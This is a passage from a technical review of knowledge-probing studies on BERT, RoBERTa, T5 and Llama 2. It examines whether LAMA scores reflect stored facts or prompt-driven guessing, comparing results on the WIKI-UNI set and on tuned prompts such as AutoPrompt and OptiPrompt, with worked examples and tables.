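To check whether place of birth was typical, Cao and colleagues calculated the Pearson correlation between the two prediction distributions in each relation. The correlation is 1 if the answers' shares on one set rise in a straight line with their shares on the other, and close to 0 if the shares have no linear relationship. They repeated the test with two other kinds of prompt, one mined from text and one found by an automatic search. For all three kinds, the correlation was above 0.8 in more than half of the relations.

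These correlations are high, but they are weaker evidence of guessing than they may seem. In another invented example, a relation has four possible answers, all of them cities. For each city, a model knows 80% of the facts that have it as the answer. On the rest, it guesses London 70% of the time, Paris 20%, and Rome and Lima 5% each. The correct answers in the skewed test set happen to have the same proportions.

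| City | Correct, skewed set | Predicted, skewed set | Correct, uniform set | Predicted, uniform set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London | 70% | 70% | 25% | 34% |
| Paris | 20% | 20% | 25% | 24% |
| Rome | 5% | 5% | 25% | 21% |
| Lima | 5% | 5% | 25% | 21% |

The correlation between the two columns of predictions is exactly 1, although the model has stored most of the facts and would score 85% on the uniform set. The stored facts add the same 20 points to every city's share of the predictions on that set, and adding a constant does not affect a Pearson correlation, so the correlation reflects only the pattern of the guesses. A high correlation therefore shows that a model favours the same answers on both sets, but not how often it guesses them instead of recalling a fact.

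The shares in Cao and colleagues' table are better evidence on that point. In the invented example, London's share of the predictions falls from 70% to 34% on the uniform set because the model knows so many of the facts. For BERT-large, the most common prediction's share fell only from 31.09% to 27.12%.

### How many errors come from favourite answers

We can use the averages in the same table to calculate a minimum for the number of questions that BERT-large missed because it gave its most common answers too often. Cao and colleagues do not report this figure.

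In a given relation, let $p$ be the share of questions to which the model gives its favourite answer, and let $a$ be the largest share of facts for which any single answer is correct. The favourite can be right for at most $a$ of the questions, so

$$\text{share missed by giving the favourite} \geq p - a$$

Because this holds in every relation, it also holds for the averages. On WIKI-UNI, BERT-large gave its most common answer in each relation to 27.12% of the questions, but that answer could be right for only about 1.68%. BERT-large therefore missed at least 25.4% of all questions by overusing one answer per relation. The same calculation for its five most common answers gives 44.4% (52.18 − 7.78). Since BERT-large missed 83.5% of the questions, overusing one answer per relation accounts for at least 30% of its errors, and overusing five accounts for at least 53%.

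On LAMA, the minimum is only 9.1% of questions for the top answer and 9.9% for the top five. The predictions are almost as concentrated there, but many more of them can be right.

These numbers are minimums, calculated as if every correct answer from BERT-large were a favourite answer. The real numbers are probably higher. We also cannot tell from them why BERT-large favoured a particular word. If the wording of the religion prompt makes "Christian" the favourite, for example, that answer would be wrong almost every time on either set, and the fault would lie mostly with the prompt.

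A constant guess could score at most 1.68% on WIKI-UNI, and BERT-large scored almost ten times as much. Most of its correct answers there must therefore have depended on the subject in some way, whether through a stored fact or a clue in the name.

### RoBERTa-large

Cao and colleagues ran the same test on RoBERTa-large, using versions of both sets that matched its vocabulary. Its precision fell from 23.65% to 13.59%. For all three kinds of prompt, the correlation between its prediction distributions on the two sets was above 0.9 in most relations.

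RoBERTa-large's predictions were even more concentrated than BERT-large's. Its three most common answers made up 56.85% of its predictions on LAMA and 55.51% on WIKI-UNI. On WIKI-UNI, its most common answer alone made up 36.53%, though no answer was correct for more than about 1.84% of the facts. By the same arithmetic, RoBERTa-large missed at least 34.7% of the questions by overusing one answer per relation, and these misses account for 40% of all its errors.

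### Later runs of the same comparison

Other researchers have since run models on both sets, usually to test a method for improving the scores. The figures below are from before those methods were applied. Wang and colleagues tested the smaller versions of BERT and RoBERTa with the hand-written prompts. Youssef, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024), in *Enhancing Fact Retrieval in PLMs through Truthfulness*, tested BERT and T5, a Google model that reads a text with one network and writes its output with another. Xu and colleagues tested four models using typed querying, in which the model chooses only among candidates of the right kind, such as cities. The last column gives the drop as a share of the LAMA score.

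| Model | Researchers | Typed querying | LAMA | WIKI-UNI | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | Cao and colleagues | No | 30.4% | 16.5% | 46% |
| RoBERTa-large | Cao and colleagues | No | 23.7% | 13.6% | 43% |
| BERT-base | Wang and colleagues | No | 29.6% | 14.8% | 50% |
| RoBERTa-base | Wang and colleagues | No | 15.2% | 8.4% | 45% |
| BERT-base | Youssef and colleagues | No | 29.3% | 14.9% | 49% |
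| BERT-large | Youssef and colleagues | No | 31.4% | 16.8% | 46% |
| T5-base | Youssef and colleagues | Yes | 14.5% | 5.9% | 59% |
| T5-large | Youssef and colleagues | Yes | 17.6% | 7.4% | 58% |
| BERT-base | Xu and colleagues | Yes | 37.1% | 20.0% | 46% |
| BERT-large | Xu and colleagues | Yes | 38.7% | 22.6% | 42% |
| RoBERTa-large | Xu and colleagues | Yes | 36.4% | 20.1% | 45% |
| Llama 2 7B | Xu and colleagues | Yes | 51.9% | 27.5% | 47% |

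Every model except T5 lost between 42% and 50% of its score. The original result is clearly not specific to one model or one research group's code. But all of these researchers used the facts that Cao and colleagues selected, and if those facts are less familiar than LAMA's, every WIKI-UNI score in the table would be lower as a result. A second, independently drawn uniform-answer set would be a stronger test.

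Wang and colleagues also report mean reciprocal rank, which gives partial credit when a model ranks the listed answer below first. A fact scores 1 if the listed answer comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on, and the measure is the average of these scores. BERT-base's mean reciprocal rank fell 18.1 points, from 39.3% on LAMA to 21.2% on WIKI-UNI, while its precision fell 14.9 points.

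If BERT-base had ranked the listed answer second in every extra miss on WIKI-UNI, the mean reciprocal rank would have fallen by only about 7.4 points, half as much as precision. Even ranking those answers last would have lowered it by only about 14.9 points. The actual drop was larger, so the listed answers must also have ranked lower among the other misses. BERT-base was therefore generally further from the listed answers on WIKI-UNI, rather than just placing a popular city narrowly ahead of the right one.

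### Why typed querying gives higher scores

BERT-large scored 30.4% and 16.5% in Cao and colleagues' experiment but 38.7% and 22.6% in Xu and colleagues', which looks inconsistent at first because both used the same hand-written prompts.

The main reason is probably that the models in the earlier experiment could answer with words of the wrong kind. Cao and colleagues worked out a type for each relation's answers, such as "city" for place of birth, and found that 68% of BERT-large's predictions had the right type, but only 51% of RoBERTa-large's. Typed querying rules out most of these mistakes. For example, when BERT-base has to choose among continents, it can no longer answer "Wales" for Snowdon.

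This also explains why RoBERTa-large gained more than BERT-large. If every prediction of the wrong type was a miss, about 45% of BERT-large's right-type predictions on LAMA were correct, compared with about 46% of RoBERTa-large's. RoBERTa-large's lower score therefore seems to come mostly from predicting the wrong type of word more often. Xu and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since BERT-large's lead on LAMA fell from 6.7 points to 2.3 with typed querying.

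The candidate lists were the same for LAMA and WIKI-UNI. Xu and colleagues started from other researchers' mLAMA lists and added every answer from either set. For BERT and RoBERTa they kept only single-token candidates. They also used a slightly different selection of facts, and their BERT version of WIKI-UNI has 62,995 instead of about 70,000. This selection may account for a little of the difference in scores, but they do not measure its effect.

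Typed querying, which lets the model choose only words of the right kind, raised BERT-large's score on both sets but widened the gap between them from 13.9 to 16.1 points. Words of the wrong kind therefore cannot be the main cause of the gap. A model that has to name a city, for example, can still name London too often.

The T5 results show that typed querying does not guarantee a high score. Youssef and colleagues let T5 give answers of several tokens, and they added to the candidate lists some of the predictions BERT made when they replaced the subject with "NA". T5's scores are therefore hard to compare directly with BERT's.

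### Larger and newer models

Llama 2 7B, which Meta released in 2023, has about twenty times as many weights as BERT-large and was trained on much more text. It scored higher than the other models on both sets, and its 27.5% on WIKI-UNI is close to BERT-large's original score on LAMA. But its score also fell the most, by 24.4 points, and the share it lost was similar to that of BERT and RoBERTa.

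Xu and colleagues tested Llama 2 slightly differently. Because it predicts each token only from the text before it, they reworded prompts in which the blank was not at the end, changing "plays in ___ position", for example, to "plays in the position of ___". They also had to score answers of several tokens, because Llama 2 splits most of the listed answers into pieces. These changes make it risky to compare Llama 2 with BERT on either set, but they matter less when comparing Llama 2's own two scores.

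Llama 2 is now well behind the best models, and more recent research has used other tests. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) uses BEAR, which has a more balanced set of answers than earlier tests. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) examines a similar preference in multiple-choice questions, measuring an option's popularity by its Wikipedia page views. Newer language models often chose a well-known wrong option over a less familiar right one. Accuracy changed greatly when the researchers kept the questions fixed and varied only the popularity of the wrong options. A method for correcting the preference improved all 22 tested models on all four datasets, by up to 54.1 percentage points.

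This design avoids a weakness of the comparison between LAMA and WIKI-UNI. Because the questions stay the same, less familiar facts cannot explain the change in accuracy. However, a multiple-choice test shows the model the tempting wrong answers, so its results do not show how often a newer model would produce them on its own when filling a blank.

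## How much does the prompt alone decide the prediction?

BERT-large favoured much the same answers on LAMA and WIKI-UNI, although the correct answers were distributed very differently. To find out where these preferences come from, Cao and colleagues replaced the subject with a mask token, so that a birthplace question read "___ was born in ___", and recorded the probability of each word at the second blank. These probabilities are the prompt-only distribution. The input contains no name, so any preference for London over Bologna must come from the prompt's wording and the model's training.

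They then compared the prompt-only distribution with the model's predictions on WIKI-UNI when the subject was visible. For all three kinds of prompt they tested, the correlation was above 0.6 in more than half of the relations.

Using WIKI-UNI matters here because, on that dataset, a model that knew every fact would give each answer about equally often. On LAMA, the same model would often answer "London", because many of the people in the dataset were born there, and its predictions could resemble the prompt-only distribution for that reason alone.

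### Guided guessing

Cao and colleagues concluded that BERT mostly does "guided guessing", which means that it picks from the answers the prompt favours, with only moderate influence from the subject. Bayes' rule shows how this could work. For a subject $s$, a prompt $t$ and a candidate answer $o$,

$$P(o \mid s, t) = \frac{P(o \mid t) \times P(s \mid o, t)}{P(s \mid t)}$$

The first factor, $P(o \mid t)$, is the prompt-only probability of the answer. The second is the probability of the subject given that answer, and the denominator is the same for every answer. *UniArk* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2024) breaks down the probability of a fact into the same factors. BERT does not calculate them separately, but they help show how strong a prompt-only preference the subject has to outweigh.

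Suppose that, from the prompt alone, the model gives London a probability of 40% and Bologna 1%. A name that is 20 times as common among people born in Bologna as among those born in London raises Bologna's score to 0.2 (0.01 × 20), still below London's 0.4. More specific information that favoured Bologna by 100 to 1 would raise its score to 1 (0.01 × 100), and the model would predict Bologna. The prompt therefore has the most influence when the model has little information about the subject.

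Cao and colleagues found that the correlation was low in a minority of relations, mainly because the subject's type can change the kind of word the model predicts. For example, when Saynova and colleagues asked GPT-2 XL where "It" or "The organisation" was founded, the model mostly predicted years. When they used the invented name "Oasis of Prejudice", it sometimes predicted London. GPT-2 XL cannot have stored a fact about something that does not exist, so a low correlation is not evidence of knowledge either.

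### Why similar totals can hide different answers

*Can Language Models be Biomedical Knowledge Bases?* (Sung, Lee and colleagues, 2021) runs the same test on BioLAMA, a biomedical version of LAMA, and explains the calculation in more detail. The test measures the correlation, across all the answers, between how often a model gives an answer and the probability it assigns to that answer when the subject is hidden. For example, a model might answer "pain" to 20 of a relation's 100 questions, or 20%, and give "pain" a probability of 30% with the subject hidden. The correlation was above 0.6 for the language models and lower for a system that searches biomedical articles.

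BERT had the highest correlation, and its accuracy changed the least when the researchers replaced subjects with synonyms. This stability is not necessarily a strength. Sung and colleagues point out that a model will also be stable if it hardly uses the subject.

The correlation can be well below 1 even when the prompt decides every prediction, because it compares how often an answer ranks first with how probable that answer is. Suppose a model ignores the subject and gives five cities probabilities of 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10%. It will answer every question with the first city, so that city's share of the predictions is 100% and the others' shares are 0%. The correlation between these shares and the probabilities is only 0.71. A correlation of 0.6 could therefore come from a model that makes almost no use of the subject.

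It could also come from a model that uses the subject well. In an invented uniform set, two people were born in each of four cities, and the prompt alone gives London 50%, Paris 25%, and Rome and Lima 12.5% each.

| Place of birth | Model A's answers | Model B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| London | London, London | Paris, Paris |
| Paris | Paris, Paris | London, London |
| Rome | Rome, London | London, Lima |
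| Lima | Lima, London | London, Rome |

Both models answer "London" four times, "Paris" twice, and "Rome" and "Lima" once each. These shares match the prompt-only distribution exactly, so both correlations are 1. But model A gets six of the eight questions right and model B gets none.

The totals only limit how many answers can be right. In this example, the limit is six, because at most two of the four "London" answers can be correct. Finding out how much the subject affects the prediction requires looking at individual questions.

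### Comparing individual questions

Wang and colleagues measured the prompt's influence by recording where the correct answer ranked among the model's predictions, first with the subject visible and then with it hidden. If the prompt alone decided the ranking, the two ranks would always be the same and their correlation would be 1. The correlation for LAMA's hand-written prompts was 0.260, apparently with BERT-base. Yang and colleagues ran the same test and found 0.322.

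On most questions, then, the rank with the subject hidden does little to predict the rank with it visible. The correlation was about the same for wrong predictions alone (0.258 for Wang and colleagues, 0.353 for Yang and colleagues). If the prompt's bias toward certain answers caused most of the errors, we might expect the correlation to increase more clearly.

However, these figures do not rule out a large effect on the score. The correlation treats a fall from 1st to 101st place the same as a fall from 10,001st to 10,101st, but only first place counts for precision. The prompt could have little effect on most of the ranking and still often decide which answer comes first when the top candidates are close.

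### How uneven the prompt-only distribution is

Xu and colleagues measured the strength of a prompt's preferences by comparing the prompt-only distribution with a uniform one, in which every candidate is equally probable. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the two distributions and then measures how far each one is from that average. If $p_i$ is the prompt-only probability of candidate $i$, $u_i$ its uniform probability and $m_i$ the average of the two, then

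$$\text{JS} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i u_i \log_2\frac{u_i}{m_i}$$

The result is 0 when the distributions are identical and cannot exceed 1. Suppose a prompt gives four cities 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%. A uniform distribution gives each city 25%, so the averages are 47.5% for the first city and 17.5% for each of the others. The two sums are 0.149 and 0.154, and the divergence is about 0.15.

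Some of LAMA's prompts produce far more uneven predictions than that. With the subject hidden in the religion prompt, BERT-base gave "Christian" a probability of about 90%. If there were ten candidates and the remaining 10% were split equally among the other nine, the divergence would be 0.53.

For RoBERTa-large, the average over LAMA's 41 relations was between 0.55 and 0.58 for every kind of prompt Xu and colleagues tried. They also found stronger preferences in BERT-large than in BERT-base. But the averages are hard to interpret, partly because the paper does not give the base of the logarithm. With natural logarithms, the maximum would be 0.69 instead of 1, and RoBERTa-large would be close to it.

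The number of candidates matters too. Even with logarithms to base 2, a prompt that put all the probability on one answer would score 0.55 with four candidates and 0.96 with a hundred. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) avoids this problem by using entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread:

$$\text{bias level} = 1 - \frac{\text{entropy}}{\text{maximum possible entropy}}$$

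This is 0 for a uniform distribution and 1 when a single answer has all the probability, however many candidates there are.

Wang and colleagues also used entropy but considered only the ten highest-ranked words. The hand-written prompts averaged 2.077, which is about the entropy of eight equally likely words. Ten equally likely words would score about 2.303. The preferences among the top ten therefore look mild, but the measure leaves out every lower-ranked word, so it cannot show how strongly the prompt favours those ten over the other candidates.

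All three measures treat a uniform distribution as the ideal, which is questionable. If more people in the training text were born in London than in Bologna, London is the better guess for an unnamed person. An uneven prompt-only distribution is therefore a problem only when it outweighs what the model has learned about the subject. This seems to have happened when BERT-base gave the religion of Albanians as "Christian", since it answered "Muslim" after Xu and colleagues corrected for the prompt's bias.

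### How many facts the prompt's favourites cover

The prompt alone does not decide most of BERT-base's correct answers. With the hand-written prompts, the answers it favours when the subject is hidden score only 5.23% on LAMA and 1.05% on WIKI-UNI. Xu and colleagues measured 37.1% and 20.0% with the subject visible. Even if BERT-base, seeing the subject, got right every fact whose answer is the favoured one, those facts would supply at most 14% of its LAMA score and 5% of its WIKI-UNI score. Yang and colleagues found similarly low LAMA scores with the subject hidden, 4.19% for BERT-large and 5.23% for RoBERTa-large.

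A prompt can strongly favour one word and still score low. The religion prompt, for example, strongly favours "Christian", which is almost never the listed answer. Always giving a relation's most frequent answer would score 22% on LAMA, which shows that the word the prompt favours is usually not that answer.

Guided guessing could also use more than one of the model's top predictions from the prompt alone. Xu and colleagues removed the facts whose answers were among these predictions and counted the rest. Their counts for BERT-base with the hand-written prompts imply the following coverage, pooled across all relations.

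| Number of top choices | LAMA facts covered | WIKI-UNI facts covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 1% |
| 2 | 11% | 5% |
| 4 | 20% | 14% |
| 8 | 27% | 21% |
| 16 | 39% | 29% |
| 32 | 53% | 37% |

A model could use clues in the subject's name to choose among eight favoured answers and get a fair number of facts right without having stored them.

But the prompt alone cannot explain all of BERT-base's correct answers. After Xu and colleagues removed every WIKI-UNI fact whose answer ranked in the top 32 with the subject hidden, BERT-base still scored 14.5% on the rest. Information about the subject, whether a stored fact or a clue in the name, must have moved those correct answers to first place.

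BERT-base did better on answers that the prompt alone made more likely. It scored 20.0% on the whole set and 14.5% on facts with answers outside the top 32, which implies about 29% on the rest if we ignore differences between relations. The prompt's bias towards these answers may have helped, or BERT-base may have learned more facts with common answers.

### Is a blank a neutral subject?

All these results depend on the mask token being a neutral replacement for the subject. This is a reasonable choice for BERT, whose training passages often had several masked words. But one mask token replaces only one token, and many names are longer. Wang and colleagues therefore used as many mask tokens as the subject had tokens. This keeps the sentence length the same, but it also gives the model information about the name's length, and the prompt-only distribution for a relation can then vary with that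 length.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that hiding the subject "may be suboptimal" for estimating a prompt's preferences. Llama 2 has no mask token, so they replaced the subject with "N/A" for that model. They took the general approach from *Calibrate Before Use*, in which Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) used inputs without content to correct a model's output probabilities. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* adapts the same method and averages the results for "N/A", an empty string and a question mark, so that the estimate depends less on any one replacement. But "N/A was born in" is unusual wording, and a model's predictions may partly reflect that.

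Replacing the subject with a pronoun makes a more natural sentence. Saynova and colleagues replaced people's names with "He" and "She", and other subjects with "It", "The city" or "The organisation". They attributed a prediction to the prompt if it was also among the model's top ten predictions after one of these replacements. The check missed "London" for "Oasis of Prejudice" because the prompts with replaced subjects produced mostly years.

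Saynova and colleagues also tested invented names, which look like real subjects but have no facts for the model to recall. GPT-2 XL completed "Balo Windhair has a citizenship of" with "Canada", and they used the pronoun check to trace this answer to the prompt. But an invented name can also hint at an answer, as when the model predicted Japan for "Hirashima Hideyoshi".

Two wordings of the same relation can favour very different answers. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* tested many prompts for the "instance of" relation, which says what kind of thing the subject is. With the subject hidden, "science" had an average probability of 8.30% across all the prompts, but 52.79% for one that described the subject as an element of the answer. *Context Variance Evaluation of Pretrained Language Models for Prompt-based Biomedical Knowledge Probing* (2022) lists "prompt preference bias"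 among three biases that can affect the results of such tests.

Using the same prompt for every subject may itself lead models to repeat answers. Shaier, Bennett and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Template-based and Template-free Language Model Probing*, tested 16 models on the Google-RE facts in two forms. One was a fixed prompt, such as "Tan Jiexi (born ___)", and the other was a sentence from Wikipedia, such as one beginning "Tan Jiexi (born December 2, ___ in Shenzhen, China)".

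The models gave the same answers more often with the fixed prompts than with the Wikipedia sentences, and the models with the highest scores did so least. For Bio ClinicalBERT, a model trained on medical text, the most common answer appeared roughly 40% more often with the fixed prompts. The fixed wording may not be the only cause, because the Wikipedia sentences contain extra clues. In the example, the date shows that the missing word is a year, while the fixed prompt could equally well continue with a place.

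## Do prompts tuned for higher scores retrieve more facts?

Petroni and colleagues expected that better prompts than their own would uncover more facts, and other researchers soon built methods to search for them automatically. By 2021 these methods had raised BERT-base's LAMA score from 31.1% to 48.6% without changing the model.

The methods choose prompts by how well they work on other facts from the same relations. These training facts do not appear in LAMA, but their answers are distributed similarly. A tuned prompt could therefore score higher because it helps the model retrieve stored facts, or because it steers the model towards answers that were common among the training facts. *Give Me the Facts!* (2023), a survey of this research, lists both explanations: tuned prompts may resemble the model's original training text more closely, or they may overfit the distribution of the facts.

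### How the methods work

Jiang and colleagues developed LPAQA, which uses mostly ordinary phrases as prompts. They searched Wikipedia for sentences containing both the subject and the answer of a training fact, then turned the words connecting the two into a prompt. They also paraphrased existing prompts by translating them into German and back. For each relation, they tried the candidates on the training facts and kept the most accurate one. With BERT-base, paraphrases of the hand-written prompts did best, scoring 34.1%.

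*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) searches for prompts that do not have to make sense. In the standard version, five tokens stand between the subject and the blank. They all start as mask tokens, and the method replaces them one at a time. At each step it uses a gradient to estimate how much each token in the vocabulary would raise the probability of the correct answers. It then tries the most promising tokens on more training facts and keeps the best. For musical instruments, the result was "fireplacemade antique son alto". Shin and colleagues reported a score of 42.9%, and Zhong and colleagues got 42.2% with the same prompts.

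OptiPrompt, by Zhong and colleagues, does not use words at all. BERT-base turns each input token into a vector, a list of 768 numbers, before processing it. AutoPrompt has to choose among the vectors of existing tokens, but OptiPrompt can use any numbers. It starts with random vectors or with those of the hand-written prompt and adjusts them in small steps to reduce the loss,

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(o_i \mid s_i, t)$$

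where $n$ is the number of training facts in the relation (800), $s_i$ and $o_i$ are the subject and answer of fact $i$, and $t$ is the prompt. The loss falls as the correct answers become more probable, whether the model retrieves them or merely favours common ones. Starting from the hand-written prompts gave the best score, 48.6%.

| Prompts (BERT-base) | 1-1 | N-1 | N-M | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
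| Hand-written | 68.0% | 32.4% | 24.7% | 31.1% |
| LPAQA | 65.0% | 35.9% | 27.9% | 34.1% |
| AutoPrompt | 58.0% | 46.5% | 34.0% | 42.2% |
| OptiPrompt | 59.6% | 54.1% | 40.1% | 48.6% |

All of the gains come from relations in which many subjects can share an answer. On the two 1-1 relations, where favouring common answers hardly helps, every kind of tuned prompt did worse than the hand-written ones. Zhong and colleagues suspect that few prompts work well for these relations and that the search has trouble finding them. Tuning did not help with place of birth either, where the hand-written "was born in" scored 21.1% and the tuned prompts scored between 19.5% and 21.1%.

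LPAQA's gain also depends on how the score weights the answers. Jiang and colleagues' best prompts for BERT-base raised the usual score by 3.0 points, but when each distinct answer counted equally, however many facts shared it, the score stayed at 22.8%. For BERT-large, the usual score rose by 7.1 points and the equally weighted score by 2.4. The improvement was therefore mostly on common answers. We would expect this if the prompts encouraged guessing, although BERT may also have stored more facts with common answers.

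### When the wording hides facts

There is good evidence that a poor prompt can hide facts. LAMA's hand-written prompt for citizenship, "is ___ citizen", calls for an adjective such as "Norwegian", but the listed answers are country names such as "Norway". BERT-base scored 0.0% with this prompt and 41.5% with LPAQA's "is a citizen of ___". Giving the same country every time would score only about 10%, so BERT-base's answers must have depended on the subjects, whether it had stored their citizenship or guessed it from their names.

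In *Can Prompt Probe Pretrained Language Models?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2022) measured the effect of wording without tuning any prompts. They wrote at least five prompts with the same meaning for each of 32 relations. BERT-large averaged 23.45% with the worst prompt for each relation, 39.08% with LAMA's own prompts, and 46.73% with the best prompt for each relation. For languages spoken, its score ranged from 3.90% to 65.44%. The best-prompt average is somewhat inflated because the best prompts were chosen after seeing the scores. But the wide range shows that a low score with one prompt is weak evidence that the facts are missing.

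### Do better prompts just fit the answers?

In their 2021 paper, Cao and colleagues tested whether higher-scoring prompts simply fitted LAMA's answer distribution better. For each kind of prompt, they compared that distribution with the prompt-only distribution, the probabilities BERT-large gives to answers when the subject is hidden. They measured the difference between the two with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If $a_i$ is answer $i$'s share of the facts and $q_i$ is its prompt-only probability,

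$$\text{KL} = \sum_i a_i \log\frac{a_i}{q_i}$$

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and has no upper limit. Swapping the two distributions usually changes the result, and Cao and colleagues do not specify which order they used.

An invented example shows how tuning can reduce the divergence without retrieving any facts. Suppose that "French" is the answer to 75% of a relation's facts and "English" to the other 25%, but the prompt alone gives French a probability of 40% and English 60%. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.25. A model that ignores the subject always answers "English" and scores 25%. Tuning the prompt until it gives French 75% and English 25% reduces the divergence to 0 and raises the score to 75%. It also lowers OptiPrompt's loss from 0.81 to 0.56. For such a model, the loss equals the divergence plus a constant, so reducing one always reduces the other.

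Cao and colleagues' results for BERT-large follow this pattern:

| Prompts | KL divergence | Precision on LAMA |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 12.27 | 30.36% |
| Mined (LPAQA) | 10.40 | 39.49% |
| Searched (AutoPrompt) | 10.27 | 40.36% |

Precision rises as the divergence falls. Cao and colleagues concluded that the higher-scoring prompts fit the answer distribution better but do not retrieve more facts. For example, on the work-location relation, "X used to work in ___" scored 11.01% with a divergence of 19.07, while "X was born in ___" scored 40.25% with a divergence of 2.21. The second prompt is about birthplace, so its higher score can hardly come from expressing the work-location relation more clearly.

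But three averages can only show an association. A prompt that calls for the right kind of word will both reduce the divergence and help the model express facts it has stored. Divergences as large as 10 or 12 suggest that the kind of word matters a great deal. They arise when one distribution gives substantial probability to words that have almost none in the other, not when the prompt gives London too much probability and Paris too little. In the citizenship relation, for example, "is ___ citizen" had a divergence of 24.67 and scored 0.00%. With "X returned to ___", which allows country names, the divergence fell to 6.32 and the score rose to 43.58%.

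The work-location example has a similar problem. "Used to work in" can be followed by an industry as easily as a city, while "was born in" is usually followed by a place or a date. People also often work in the country where they were born, so information about their birthplace could help a model answer. BERT-base scored 29.8% with the same "used to work in" prompt, which suggests that BERT-large scored 11.01% partly because it happens to do poorly with this wording.

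The divergence also predicts precision poorly across relations. "X is a small ___", a mined prompt for the "instance of" relation, had a divergence of 13.98 and scored 52.60%. Both "X returned to ___" and "X was born in ___" scored lower, although their divergences were much lower too.

Shin and colleagues' results give separate evidence that fitting the distribution matters. AutoPrompt beat the hand-written prompts by 11.8 points on LAMA, but by 19.0 points on a test set drawn from the same collection as its training facts. Better retrieval alone would not obviously explain the much larger gain on the second test set.

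### Tuning prompts for a model without facts

Zhong and colleagues tested directly whether prompts can learn from the training facts. They tuned prompts on a copy of BERT-base whose weights were all random. This model had never been trained on text, so any correct answers beyond chance must come from the tuning. In a second test, they randomised only the token vectors and kept the rest of the trained network. Each word still had its own vector, but the vector no longer carried the word's meaning.

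OptiPrompt scored an average of 16.6% across the 41 relations on the fully random model and 20.3% on the one with random token vectors. In both cases, about 16 points came from giving the most frequent answer in the training facts. AutoPrompt scored 0% on the first model and about 4% on the second.

Most of the few remaining points seem to come from clues in the subjects' names. With random token vectors, OptiPrompt scored 42.8% on the relation for the place where a law or office applies, and only 8.0 of those points came from the most frequent training answer. Subjects such as "Governor of Tasmania" contain the answer, so the prompt may have led the network to copy a word from the name.

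As with the constant-answer baseline, subtracting these scores from OptiPrompt's 48.6% would not isolate stored knowledge. The scores may also underestimate how much a prompt can learn from the training facts when it is tuned on a trained model. AutoPrompt got nothing right on the fully random model, but for six relations its prompts made the trained BERT-base give the most frequent training answer more than 95% of the time.

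One of these six prompts, for positions that people have held, contains the words "explorers voting municipal" and "consecrated". With it, BERT-base answered "bishop" whatever the subject and scored 27.2%, compared with 8.0% for the hand-written prompt. Shin and colleagues had tried to prevent this by excluding proper nouns and all the training answers from the prompts, which ruled out "bishop" but still allowed "consecrated". They acknowledged that AutoPrompt's prompts often just make the most common answer more likely, and suggested balancing the training facts.

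Even a small, natural change can have this effect. LPAQA's prompt for the same relation adds only the word "a", turning "has the position of ___" into "has the position of a ___". With this change, BERT-base answered "bishop" to 50.9% of the questions, up from 9.5%, although it is the right answer to only 27.3%. The score doubled to 16.1%.

OptiPrompt also makes very different models score more alike. Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues (2023), in *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?*, tested 15 models on a version of LAMA where always giving the most common answer scores 26.9%. The models averaged 22.0% with hand-written prompts and 43.4% with OptiPrompt, while the standard deviation of their scores fell from 9.2 to 5.4 points. GPT-2 rose from 7.2% to 39.3%. We would expect this if OptiPrompt gave every model the same information about common answers.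 But GPT-2 reads only the text before the blank, which put it at a disadvantage with the hand-written prompts, and some of its gain probably comes from removing that disadvantage.

### Easy and hard facts

To separate the two explanations, Zhong and colleagues divided LAMA into easy and hard facts, based on whether they could predict each fact from the training facts. A fact counted as easy if any of three predictors got it right. One was Naive Bayes, the word-counting method that guesses from names. The other two were the random versions of BERT, but this time the researchers trained the models' own weights on the training facts instead of tuning a prompt. This gave 10,546 easy facts and 23,493 hard ones.

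| Prompts (BERT-base) | Easy facts | Hard facts |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 41.5% | 24.3% |
| LPAQA | 47.0% | 25.6% |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2% | 26.7% |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6% | 33.0% |

AutoPrompt improved on the hand-written prompts by 26.7 points on easy facts but only 2.4 on hard ones. OptiPrompt gained 34.1 points on easy facts and 8.7 on hard ones. Based on the results for each relation, easy facts account for about 12 points of OptiPrompt's overall gain of 17.5, and hard facts for about 5.

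The gains can differ greatly between relations. Judging by the counts, the easy facts about positions in sports teams are exactly those with the answer "midfielder". AutoPrompt got all of these right and none of the others, so its 41.7% is the score it would get by always answering "midfielder". OptiPrompt got only 4.3% of the others right.

In the religion relation, the easy facts are exactly those with the answer "Islam". AutoPrompt again got all of them right, but only 14.6% of the rest. OptiPrompt got 96.9% of the Islam facts and 53.0% of the rest, compared with 1.4% of the rest for the hand-written prompt. A constant guess could not produce OptiPrompt's scores, so OptiPrompt must have helped BERT-base use some information about the subjects.

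Some of the gain on hard facts comes from repairing bad prompts. The hand-written prompts for the citizenship, religion and continent relations tend to produce the wrong kind of word, and these three relations account for about a third of OptiPrompt's net gain. Fixing such prompts still counts as better retrieval, but it does not require a sophisticated search for prompts. On the hard citizenship facts, LPAQA's "is a citizen of ___" scored 31.9%, most of the way to OptiPrompt's 39.0%.

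The split may not cleanly separate guessed facts from stored ones. BERT may have stored many of the easy facts, even though they could be guessed. And as Zhong and colleagues point out, other patterns in the training facts might predict some of the hard ones. For example, OptiPrompt correctly placed Francis Hagerup's work in Oslo and William Lyon Mackenzie King's in Ottawa, while AutoPrompt gave Copenhagen and Montreal. Hagerup and King were prime ministers of Norway and Canada. A model could get both right by linking each name with a country and politics, then choosing the capital, without having stored where either man worked.

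### Tuned prompts on WIKI-UNI

Xu and colleagues tested all four kinds of prompt on LAMA and on WIKI-UNI, where favouring common answers does little to raise the score. They used typed querying. For each prompt, they also found the model's top answer with the subject hidden and calculated the score from giving that answer every time.

| Prompts (BERT-base) | LAMA | Favourite answer alone, LAMA | WIKI-UNI |
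|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 37.1% | 5.23% | 20.0% |
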